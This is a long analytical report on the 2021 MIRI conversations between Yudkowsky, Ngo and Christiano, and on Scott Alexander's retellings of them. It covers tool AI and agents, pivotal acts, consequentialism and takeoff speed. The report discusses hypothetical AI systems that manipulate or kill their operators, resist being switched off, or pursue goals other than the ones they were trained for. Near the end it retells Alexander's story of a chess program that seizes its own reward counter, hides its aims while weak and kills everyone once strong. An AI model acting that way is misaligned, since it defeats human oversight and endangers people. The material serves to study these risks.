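# Scott Alexander's retellings of the 2021 MIRI conversations on AI agents and takeoff speed

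## The 2021 conversations and the blog that retold them

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs, with some emails, documents and comments, in which researchers argued about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and how suddenly it will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the discussions in the autumn of 2021 and began publishing them that November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in almost all of them. Richard Ngo questioned him on whether a very capable AI could be useful without pursuing goals of its own. Paul Christiano disputed his view that AI might go from being a minor part of the economy to being able to end the world, with few stages in between. Early in 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, condensed both debates for general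 readers.

### The people

By 2021 Yudkowsky had spent about two decades arguing that machines much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity unless someone first solved alignment, or getting an AI to do what its makers intend. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to remake the world over decades, as industrial machinery had. Alexander followed that debate as it happened. He recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that he had found Yudkowsky's circle only a few months earlier, so he had been a reader for thirteen years by the time of the 2021 debates.

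Ngo worked at OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. Alexander introduced him on Astral Codex Ten as a member of the company's "Futures team". Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When Alexander reported that move on his blog, he disclosed as a conflict of interest that he knew Christiano and thought him "generally great". Alexander had ties to both sides of the second debate.

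The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, also lists as participants Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nearly everyone involved already believed that AI could kill everybody, but they disagreed about how likely that was and what might prevent it. Alexander warned that most of his readers would "probably think both participants are crazy".

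### Why MIRI held the conversations in public

By one account from inside the organization, MIRI mostly withdrew from outside discussion between 2018 and 2020 to concentrate on research. In that time it did not answer Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), the main statement of the case for gradual change. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a MIRI staff member wrote that the silence did not mean agreement, and gave as reasons other priorities and views that had "a lot of pieces to articulate".

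Yudkowsky had meanwhile grown gloomier. According to MIRI's summary of his position in early September 2021, he found the situation "incredibly grim" because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising ideas of his own. He was also tired of arguing with one proposal at a time, which he compared to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines who replace each failed design with a more complicated one. So MIRI opened a server on Discord, a group-chat service, and invited people who disagreed. It then published the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw" so that outsiders could see how such arguments go.

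### What the logs look like

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated the sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The first, on 5 September, ran in two blocks of about ninety minutes each, with a break between them. Spectators could read along live and post suggestions during the break. The session ended at 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time. The participants typed quickly and often replied to a message two or three back, so MIRI moved some messages for clarity when it prepared the log. It also fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added links, and merged channels where a conversation had jumped from one to another. It redacted only the names of people who preferred not to appear.

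Between sessions, the discussion continued in shared documents, where people could comment line by line. Ngo summarized the first session there, and Yudkowsky twice objected to the wording of the first paragraph. Ngo had first written that Yudkowsky claimed "our alignment techniques will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "lying down and dying", when he meant that present efforts were on course to fall far short. Ngo rephrased the claim, but Yudkowsky objected again because the new version still contained an unconditional "will". Two days after the first draft, Ngo offered to add "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted.

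Experiences like this led Yudkowsky to open the published log with a note, dated 6 November, asking readers not to describe any idea as his "main" one or any point as his "key" one. He explained that his arguments depend on what the other person finds hard to believe, so a reader who picks out a central one is guessing at his state of mind, often wrongly. He suggested writing "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He also conceded that he had arrived with things he wanted to say while Ngo had arrived with questions, which makes some of his early answers look evasive.

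The log with Christiano is structured differently. On 14 September, at Ngo's earlier request, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's three-year-old essay "Takeoff Speeds" section by section, typing his objections into the chat for more than four hours. Christiano did not reply until 10:15 that evening, and the two then argued until after midnight.

### The transcripts

Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series, and he credits Matthew Graves in *2021 MIRI Conversations* with much of the formatting. The series has three parts and twelve logs.

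| Log | Sessions (2021) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September | Whether an AI strong enough to protect the world can be made safe |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September | Whether Yudkowsky's abstractions yield predictions; how governments will respond |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September | Sudden or gradual arrival of powerful AI |
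| Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | 18–20 September | How an AI might come to turn on its makers |
| Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September | What each side's view predicts |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September | Trend lines and economic effects |
| More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September | Whether early prototypes will matter little |
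| Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October | How to forecast technology at all |
| Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | 25 September | Ngo's own case, with comments |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | 4 October | How deep the thinking behind a pivotal act must be |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November | Near-term predictions; human evolution |
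| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November | Why capabilities may generalize better than alignment |

MIRI's list also includes two essays: Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's "biological anchors" method, which forecasts advanced AI partly by comparing computers with brains, and a reply by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2021) posted the Christiano log on 22 November. MIRI (2022) posted the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, on its own site on 2 March. By then Bensinger (2022) had opened a question-and-answer thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, on the AI Alignment Forum, where several of the debaters answered readers.

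Alexander quotes from two of the twelve chat logs. His January retelling is based on the first. His April retelling is based on the third, along with Christiano's 2018 essay, Yudkowsky's paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) and the comments that readers and both debaters left under the published log. The choice of logs matters most for Ngo, because a retelling of the first log alone shows him mostly asking questions. Later in September he remarked that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views", and he wrote the document of 25 September to set out more of his own views.

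### Practically a book review

Few people were going to read all of the logs. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, calls them "a bit hard to decipher", partly because the debaters tended to talk past each other. The reader who wrote the notes in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* found the second log "frustrating to read" and complained that it spent too long on how people should argue.

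Alexander had a large audience and often explained long, difficult texts to it. He first pointed to the series in a monthly list of links. The item, which an online index of his blog files under *Paul Christiano*, lists the first three logs. On 18 January 2022 he published "Practically-A-Book Review: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents" on Astral Codex Ten, explaining that he had been trying to "trudge through" the dialogues and "might as well blog about the ones I've finished".

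The label in the title is partly a joke about length, but Alexander does treat the debate as a reviewer treats a book. He explains the background, quotes long passages, paraphrases the difficult ones, supplies examples and says who convinced him. A reviewer, unlike a minute-taker, may skip chapters and argue with the author.

Two more posts followed. The same index dates the one on biological anchors to 23 February 2022, under *Ajeya*, and the Christiano post to 4 April, under *Superintelligence*. The April post's title drops the book-review label, though the method is much the same. Its sources were messier because the dispute was scattered over several years of essays and chats, and Alexander told readers he would summarize it "as if it all happened at once".

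### The vocabulary

"Tool AI" is Alexander's main term in the January retelling, where he connects it with the engineer Eric Drexler. A tool AI does one kind of task well but has no general planning ability. A chess engine, for example, can beat every living human at chess but cannot drive a car or form a plan to learn how. An agent chooses actions or plans because of the results they lead to. A delivery robot behaves as an agent when it finds the front gate locked and tries the side entrance.

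Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly used other words, the important one being "consequentialism". In this debate it means searching for, and selecting, whatever leads to a given outcome, and has nothing to do with the moral theory of that name. MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's description of a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". He gave the example of a cat, which moves differently if the mouse is somewhere else but still catches it. Alexander wrote that both debaters were using "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like".

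An oracle is an AI that answers questions or proposes plans, such as a plan to end world hunger, but does not carry out the plans. A pivotal act is an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train modern AI. He offered it to convey how drastic such an act would have to be, and said he did not plan to do it.

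These systems are trained by gradient descent. If a language model reads "the cat sat on the" and gives "mat" too low a probability, the training program works out how each of the network's many numbers contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. Nobody writes down the rules that result, which is why both sides could disagree so widely about what such training would produce.

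The second debate is about the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms the world. Takeoff is slow, or gradual, if large intermediate effects come first, and fast, or sudden, if they do not. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander notes that output currently takes about 25 years to double. Takeoff would be slow if output doubled between 2040 and 2044 and again in 2045, and fast if growth stayed ordinary until one system transformed the world within a week.

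In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. For example, a coding assistant helps a laboratory finish its next model early, and that model is a better coding assistant. In the chat, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

### How to judge a retelling

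A summary has to leave things out, so omission alone is not a fault. It is more useful to compare each retelling with its sources and note what Alexander kept, dropped, added and reordered. He announced some of the changes, such as the merged chronology of the April post, but readers can find others only by reading the logs.

A retelling can follow the transcript closely without the debaters recognizing their views in it. Ngo's summary of September 2021 was careful and sympathetic, but Yudkowsky still rejected its wording twice. This report therefore counts a participant as recognizing a summary only if he said so, not if he stayed silent or helped with the draft. Alexander asked Yudkowsky a question for the January post and printed the answer. For the April post, he learned from Christiano that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. These exchanges show that Alexander consulted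 both men, but that is weaker evidence of recognition than their approval of the finished text would be.

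## What Yudkowsky and Ngo argued in September 2021

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then. So when they met on 5 and 8 September, they argued mostly about whether an AI could be good enough at research to help solve alignment but still be unable or disinclined to take over the world.

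### From a pivotal act to a dangerous search

This section presents Yudkowsky's case as a list of steps, which he never did himself. The order comes from combining his answers in the two sessions with the notes Soares wrote afterward.

Yudkowsky expected that once someone could build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of subjects as people can), only a few groups would have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that, too many people would have a program that would destroy the world if they turned it up far enough. He argued that one of the first groups must therefore use its AGI for a pivotal act to prevent this. He knew of no such act that people could manage unaided. If there were one, he said, we could do it now.

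The plan for a pivotal act must therefore be hard to find and must work in a complicated world, so finding it takes consequentialism, in Yudkowsky's sense, on a large scale. He thought it made no difference whether the AI acted on the plan or only wrote it down. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email is no safer than letting it send them straight to the laboratory.

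Yudkowsky thought that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and that the easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and fit together. Training would therefore probably produce such patterns before it produced a separate trick for each subproblem, and the resulting skill would carry over to tasks that nobody trained for. He compared preventing this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Training might make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. When Ngo summarized him as seeing a deep link between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world, Yudkowsky answered that intellectual problems were not special, and that the same link exists for chipping flint handaxes if you learn to do it in a very general way.

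This leaves open what the skill is aimed at. Yudkowsky said that if you optimize hard for one thing, you get "contextual correlates" of it instead. Natural selection favored whatever spread our genes, but it produced people who want food and sex, and hardly anyone whose explicit aim is to spread their genes. People even use contraception, a stock example that isn't in the log. Similarly, an AI rewarded for obedience might come to want something that only accompanied obedience in training.

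Soares restated the argument by comparing a working plan to a laser. Its parts all point in the same direction, and it keeps correcting itself when it meets an obstacle. We want it to correct for obstacles like fog and mirrors. A person trying to switch the AI off is also an obstacle, but we want the plan to give in to that one, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for. He could be fairly sure that a plan clever enough to change history was aimed at some goal, but not at all sure which goal. Rohin Shah later wrote his own summary of the debate, which opens the last log that MIRI published.

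Yudkowsky qualified nearly all of this with the words "by default". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, you could build a superintelligence that believed two plus two was five. His position is therefore harder to refute than it looks, because showing that a safe system is possible in principle does not contradict it. But his case also depends on what present methods will find first, and he supported his view of that with analogies and his own sense of how intelligence works, with little direct evidence.

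### What a less agentic system might do

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He thought that systems trained mostly to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. They might understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic.

Ngo argued that people are a poor guide here because of how they evolved. Our ancestors had to survive and compete for power within a tribe. They also faced what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes can pass on very little of what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, and evolution favored flexible learners. An AI trained on mathematics has no such history. Because evolution had barely optimized human brains for science, Ngo inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level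 of skill at science than one with the same level of skill at taking over the world.

Yudkowsky accepted the genomic bottleneck without argument. He also made a large concession, that a shallow system might be able to prove hard theorems. He said that if aliens offered a safe superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, there would be a plausible way to save the world. People could try to build a shallow system that memorized an enormous number of proof patterns and searched through them, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He said he would switch to that research at once if anyone could show him a pivotal act that required only proving theorems.

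Yudkowsky did not think this carried over to science. A computer can check a formal proof, but scientific results have to make sense to the people who judge them. A scientist must also form hypotheses about the real world, so the AI would be modeling that world. Designing an experiment already involves planning, because it means looking for a setup whose consequences will tell two hypotheses apart. Ngo replied that these are matters of degree. An AI that reads the output of a particle collider needs much less contact with the world than a chief executive does. He imagined a research system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that by his recollection trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or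 pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold increase did not surprise him, but Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold increase after seeing a tenfold one.

Yudkowsky and Ngo each accused the other's side of a predictable error. Yudkowsky said that people who do not know what theorem-proving and manipulating people have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo said that people who do not know how abilities work will also treat separate abilities as one. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would assume that anything that can see can also hear. Both errors are real, and neither man could tell which was larger in this case.

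Yudkowsky kept returning to the question of what anyone would use the weakened system for. He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe one. Ngo had no specific task to suggest beyond alignment research, which Yudkowsky considered worse than building nanomachines because it involves writing AI code and modeling human psychology in detail. In the second session, Ngo suggested that an AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to trust each other, or might produce arguments and demonstrations that scared world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought the first idea was politically impossible at the level required. He thought the second involved superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align.

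This was a fair question, and Ngo admitted that he should think more about acts he was willing to defend. But it assumes that some single act has to save the world, a framing that Ngo said "builds in doom by default". He expected the first capable systems to create great wealth and useful science, in a world that had begun to take AGI seriously. Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could end the world. They agreed to keep to the pivotal act framing to stop the conversation from sprawling. As a result, they mostly did not debate the assumption behind Yudkowsky's claim that the AI must be powerful.

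### The cat and the mouse

On 8 September Ngo tried to locate consequentialism in the brain. He said the visual cortex does impressive things but seems to recognize patterns rather than search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal has only a visual cortex, and that other parts of a cat have to find movements that result in catching the mouse.

Ngo then suggested that most of the cat's consequentialism must lie between the part of its brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves its limbs. Yudkowsky was unsure of the anatomy and suspected that he also disagreed with the idea. As far as he knew, a cat does not imagine several chases and choose the best. When it misses a mouse, small changes take place all over its brain, and it uses the adjusted patterns the next time. No single pattern has to contain a search. The patterns all tend toward catching the mouse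 because past adjustments shaped them, and evolution shaped the rules by which the brain makes those adjustments. People's brains work this way too, but people also do more explicit planning, which he said was part of why we have spaceships and cats do not.

If Yudkowsky is right, engineers could inspect every part of a network, find nothing that looks like a goal or a planner, and still have a system that reliably steers toward some result. He warned against concluding that a network has no consequentialism because checking its neurons one at a time reveals none.

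Yudkowsky's cat example is a persuasive account of how purposeful behavior can come from parts without purposes, but it also helps Ngo. In Yudkowsky's description, a cat's consequentialism is made of "bits and pieces" fitted to a cat's life, and the cat does not apply it to chess or to overthrowing its owner. The example shows that training can spread goal-directedness through a brain, but not that the result will be general. Yudkowsky had to turn to the example of humans to argue for that.

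### The planner that considers only hypothetical situations

Ngo next asked about an AI that makes superhuman plans but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to choose the plans. Ngo replied that if the visual cortex can decide which objects it sees without pursuing any goal, a planning system might be able to decide which plans to output in the same way. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path to an outcome, so whatever selects good plans is selecting for outcomes.

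After a break Ngo produced a better version:

1. The system takes two inputs, a description of a situation and a goal.
2. It outputs a plan that would lead from that situation to that goal.
3. The operators describe a situation that they are not in.
4. The plan would achieve the goal if somebody carried it out there, but the system is not trying to bring about anything here.

In an example that neither man used, the operators might describe an imaginary city with a flooding river and ask for a plan to keep its streets dry. The system would have to reason about dams, money and stubborn landowners, but that would not mean it wanted anything from the people reading the plan. Ngo later defined consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals, and his planner has only the skill.

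Yudkowsky said that a system that cared only about hypothetical problems would possibly be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He did not call the idea incoherent, but he gave several reasons for thinking the system would still be dangerous. Training a network on hypothetical problems might not make it care only about them, just as selection for genetic fitness did not produce creatures who care only about fitness. Even if it did, a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the hypothetical situation might do the same to real ones. And if someone entered the actual state of the world as the "hypothetical" situation, the system would become a dangerous planner without any internal change. He said the danger lay in "the structure of planning" and that people had wrongly placed it in caring about reality.

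Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is one, but said the hypothetical planner is only "one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind.

That reply shows convincingly that a careless or malicious person could turn such a planner into an agent with almost no work, so its makers cannot treat it as a harmless reference book. The reply is much weaker as an argument that the planner would itself slip something harmful into a plan for people who use it carefully. If a system really does choose whatever best meets the stated goal in the stated situation, deceiving its reader doesn't help unless the plan needs the deception to succeed. Yudkowsky's case then rests on his first reason, that training might not produce what we asked for. Ngo could accept the whole argument about the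 structure of planning and still think that training might produce what we asked for.

### Plans that are mostly harmless

Ngo accepted that his planner's output could have one side that helps the person carrying out the plan and another that works against them. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the two, but thought training might make the harmful side small. For instance, the AI could be allowed to give only a short, broad description, which would leave little room for tricks. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. He said that humans distinguish between solving the problem and manipulating the operators, but the AI need not. He also argued that the amount of hard thinking behind a plan matters, not its length, since he could immediately write a program that printed an instruction telling Ngo to go and save the world.

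Ngo then asked whether people could train a system somewhat more capable than humans to spend 99% of its time on the actual problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He argued that the AI would not have to recognize the two categories. People don't treat walking and thinking as fundamentally different kinds of action, he said, yet evolution left a considerable split between them.

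Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he argued, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought. He is surely right about that case, but his answer switches from manipulation to killing and assumes a system capable enough to succeed at it. Ngo wanted to know how far training can reduce the share of time a system spends on such thoughts, and at what level of ability that stops working.

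Yudkowsky asked whether an AI might design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized skills and no general ability to learn new subjects. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differs from protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky called the question a possible crux, and said that if the two tasks were alike, we could perhaps just use AlphaFold 3.

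Ngo proposed measuring the risk by comparing how much extra reward a nanoengineering AI would get in training from starting to model people with how much it would get from becoming better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though evolution never rewarded them for building power plants. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting rivals produced the brains that later built reactors. Ngo thought this held only for creatures that have to learn everything anew in each generation, which brought them back to the genomic bottleneck. He felt they had already discussed this and moved on. This is perhaps the most regrettable place where the conversation broke off, because researchers could try to measure the comparison he proposed.

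### What does the theory predict?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo opened by criticizing Yudkowsky's record. In 2008 Yudkowsky had told Robin Hanson that AI would become powerful through recursive self-improvement. Systems like GPT-3 had since become surprisingly capable just because companies made them bigger. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had put too much trust in one powerful abstraction and was now doing the same with consequentialism.

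Yudkowsky described the mistake differently. He still believed that an AGI, once it was already good enough, would go much further through recursive self-improvement, but he had overlooked a duller route that came first, in which someone uses 10,000 specialized chips and makes progress. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it includes the unspoken premise that nothing else will intervene. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should state such premises aloud.

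Ngo concluded that another surprising revolution in AI would weaken the argument that consequentialist AI would lead to extinction, even if nobody could predict what it would be. Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for this by telling people to prepare for a "miracle", but asked why anyone should expect the surprise to come in that particular place. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible chance. Yudkowsky put the chance of a miracle saving us below 10%, largely because we would be unprepared to use one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition. Yudkowsky described the difference as "something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours".

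They turned to expected utility, the theory behind Yudkowsky's talk of consequentialism. To find the expected utility of a plan, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that plan, and add up the results:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

The theory's ideal agent picks the plan with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks capable minds will approximate this agent because minds that depart from it waste resources. In the earlier session he had described someone who pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades an orange for an apple. Trading the other orange at the same price would leave that person with two apples, down from five. In his view, training that penalizes such waste will push the parts of a mind to work together, and from outside the mind will look increasingly as if it had one set of values and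 one set of probabilities.

Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honor leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky answered that either an observer can see honor as helping the agent reach some outcome, or optimization for other outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo noted that people do not regard their instinct against killing as a means to anything, yet evolution gave it to them. Yudkowsky thought this showed how poorly people understand their own workings, since the structure could be there without their knowing. Together, his two possibilities cover nearly any trait an agent might have, so it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

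After a break, Ngo asked for successful predictions as evidence. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo program, since creatures trained to run around the savanna also went to the moon. He predicted that an AI trained until it solves many new problems will tend to divide its resources by multiplying each outcome's value by its likelihood. Ngo wanted a prediction that people could already check. Yudkowsky said the theory mostly predicts things we already know, such as "People want stuff." For example, people look for ways around regulations that stop them from making money. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which gets no credit for predicting that people enjoy sex, because everyone already knows it.

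Ngo answered that people have often become attached to elegant theories that fit the facts they already had. He said advance predictions were the best protection science had found against this, and he was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed unworried by the lack of them. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction the idea of probability had ever produced, and Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random quantities behave. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every useful algorithm that relies on expected utility in his favor, but he thought this was too easy a victory and didn't help predict what would appear inside an AGI.

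Yudkowsky's more serious defense was that we have only two examples of general optimizers, natural selection and humans, and have already seen what both did. Someone who refuses to reason from them will still make forecasts, he argued, but from an unstated theory. He compared our position to that of a person lost in a forest, who should work out which way is north and then walk with less confidence than if he had a map. Ngo replied that he thought we were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the flaws in the theory that we are lost mattered a good deal.

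Ngo made the stronger case in this exchange. Yudkowsky is right that one can reason from facts already known. But Ngo would also expect the facts Yudkowsky listed, that people want things and get around obstacles, so they don't favor either man's view of AI. They support a loose claim about how minds work, but the forecast of catastrophe needs a strict claim about what training will produce first. Soares thought the discussion was going in a circle, and they dropped the subject.

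Later in the session, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to identifying a disagreement that future events might settle. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky expected no long "half-capable" period between shallow pattern-memorizers and dangerous planners, while Ngo's hopes depended on one, because people could use it to practice alignment on real systems. Yudkowsky would not rule out such a period, but he thought nobody could get an AI to make two strawberries that were identical at the level of cells, though not of molecules, and put them on a plate without the world ending. Ngo called this a reasonable bar. At the end, Ngo said that he had not yet changed his mind much, and that a surprising amount now seemed to depend on the speed of takeoff.

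### Ngo's written case

In the document he shared on 25 September, Ngo argued that AI programs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachines, which he considered a different order of problem.

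Ngo saw no sharp line between memorizing patterns and understanding. He argued that a system memorizing more and more real-world patterns has to start grasping them abstractly, and so gradually builds a picture of the world. He admitted that his view deserved less credit because he had formed it after the GPT models appeared, and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before then. Yudkowsky agreed about the process but doubted that it could bring networks built like GPT to a human depth of understanding. When the two spoke again on 4 October, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

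The obvious objection to Ngo's view was that a modest change from chimpanzee brains to ours seems to have made possible everything from farming to spaceflight. Ngo thought the two brains were too similar, and the time between them too short, for a major new way of thinking to have evolved. He explained the gap by our larger brains, by small adaptations that make human infants attend to language and copy others, and by the culture we grow up in. On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but nothing directed it toward science. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they should not get a similar sudden gain from it later.

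Ngo then reversed the comparison, arguing that an AI trained only to answer questions, and as good at it as a person, would find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find science. His draft called this system an "oracle", but he removed the word after Yudkowsky objected that an AI which produces plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor. Yudkowsky said his reply applied equally to AIs that answer questions, and asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world. Another participant, Beth Barnes, questioned the analogy because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more closely related than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Her objection is strong, because a system that can accurately predict the results of different actions already has most of what it needs to choose between them.

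Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture of what separates GPT-like systems from AGI, but would not describe it because a correct description would help people build AGI. Withholding it may have been responsible, but it left Ngo's account of the chimpanzees without a full alternative. Ngo could only ask how to continue without spreading dangerous information.

Ngo distinguished learning from text and video, reinforcement learning on limited tasks (training by reward, probably from human feedback), and reinforcement learning on long-term goals in rich environments. He thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly in the third way. He expected these to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to make, and he thought AIs trained on limited tasks would have changed the situation by then. Yudkowsky doubted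 that the difficulty of making environments would slow progress, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

In the last part of the document, which was about governments, Ngo guessed that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as went into banning chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought it would take something closer to the First World War, because AI is profitable and former allies would have to shut down their own computing clusters. Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical weapons ban, but pointed out that all the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, and Yudkowsky shifted somewhat toward Shulman's view.

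Writing all this down made Ngo less optimistic. He decided that the measures he had in mind needed more competent effort than governments were likely to make, and he raised his estimate of the risk from AI. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism "less convincing" than he expected.

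## The January 2022 retelling of the Ngo dialogue, compared with the transcript

Alexander's January post is about 4,500 words long, and roughly a quarter of it is quotation. The transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogue is close to 30,000 words (about 173,000 characters) without readers' comments, so the retelling is between a sixth and a seventh as long.

Alexander quotes one message at length from 5 September, in which Yudkowsky explains why somebody will have to perform a pivotal act, but nothing that Ngo typed that day. His other long quotations all come from two stretches of 8 September, each lasting less than half an hour. Readers therefore first see Ngo's own words midway through his second session, after he has dropped or refined several proposals.

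### The opening assumptions

Alexander begins by saying that AI safety has become a respectable and well-funded field, and that Yudkowsky has been going around "Cassandra-like", telling its members that their plans will fail. He moves the comparison with inventors of perpetual motion machines to the start, though Yudkowsky made it on the second day. Most of this is fair. But Yudkowsky had complained in a comment of 10 September that people kept depicting him as a fatalist, when he meant his forecasts to depend on what people did. Alexander omits that condition when he writes "they are doomed".

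Alexander then lists three things that both men "seem to accept, if only for the sake of argument":

1. Superintelligent AI is coming, potentially soon and potentially very suddenly.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI could destroy the world if it wanted to.
3. AIs will probably malfunction catastrophically unless someone specifically programs them not to.

Ngo accepted that superintelligence could be that dangerous. On 14 September, in his second log with Yudkowsky, he said they agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous. The claim about timing is hard to reject because it is qualified by "potentially". Ngo told Yudkowsky he was quite uncertain how much time would pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that threatens everyone's existence.

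Ngo did not accept that AIs malfunction catastrophically by default. A few minutes into the first session, he said that he was "fairly uncertain" how hard alignment would be, and that the evidence of the last decade suggested it would be easier than people had thought. He expected that an AI could, by default, become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. Later he suggested that if developers trained an AI on a lot of data rewarding obedience, obedience might constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. Yudkowsky disputed much of this. Alexander lists as common ground much of what they were arguing about. His qualifier "for the sake of argument" doesn't make the claim accurate, because Ngo didn't grant it on those terms either.

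Alexander says Yudkowsky wrote the pivotal act premise "without much pushback from Richard". This fits Ngo's first response, which was simply to suggest an act. About three hours later, Ngo objected to the framing, then agreed to work within it for the time being. Alexander leaves out the objection. He also ends his quotation about melting every GPU just before Yudkowsky adds that "we should do some other thing instead".

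### The chess program that seizes its own score

To explain why an AI would malfunction, Alexander tells a story that isn't in the transcript. Developers train a chess program by telling it to increase a number in its memory, which they raise whenever it wins. Once the program is clever enough to change the number directly, doing so is easier than winning at chess. But people might stop it, and they are using atoms that it could turn into chips for storing bigger numbers. Its best strategy is therefore to play good chess while it is weak, then kill everyone and change the number directly once it is strong enough.

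Alexander says that, as far as he knows, neither man is "wedded to this particular story". He offers variants in which the program learns to make people press a reward button, or comes to like boards with more white pieces than black. He also gives the stock example of birth control.

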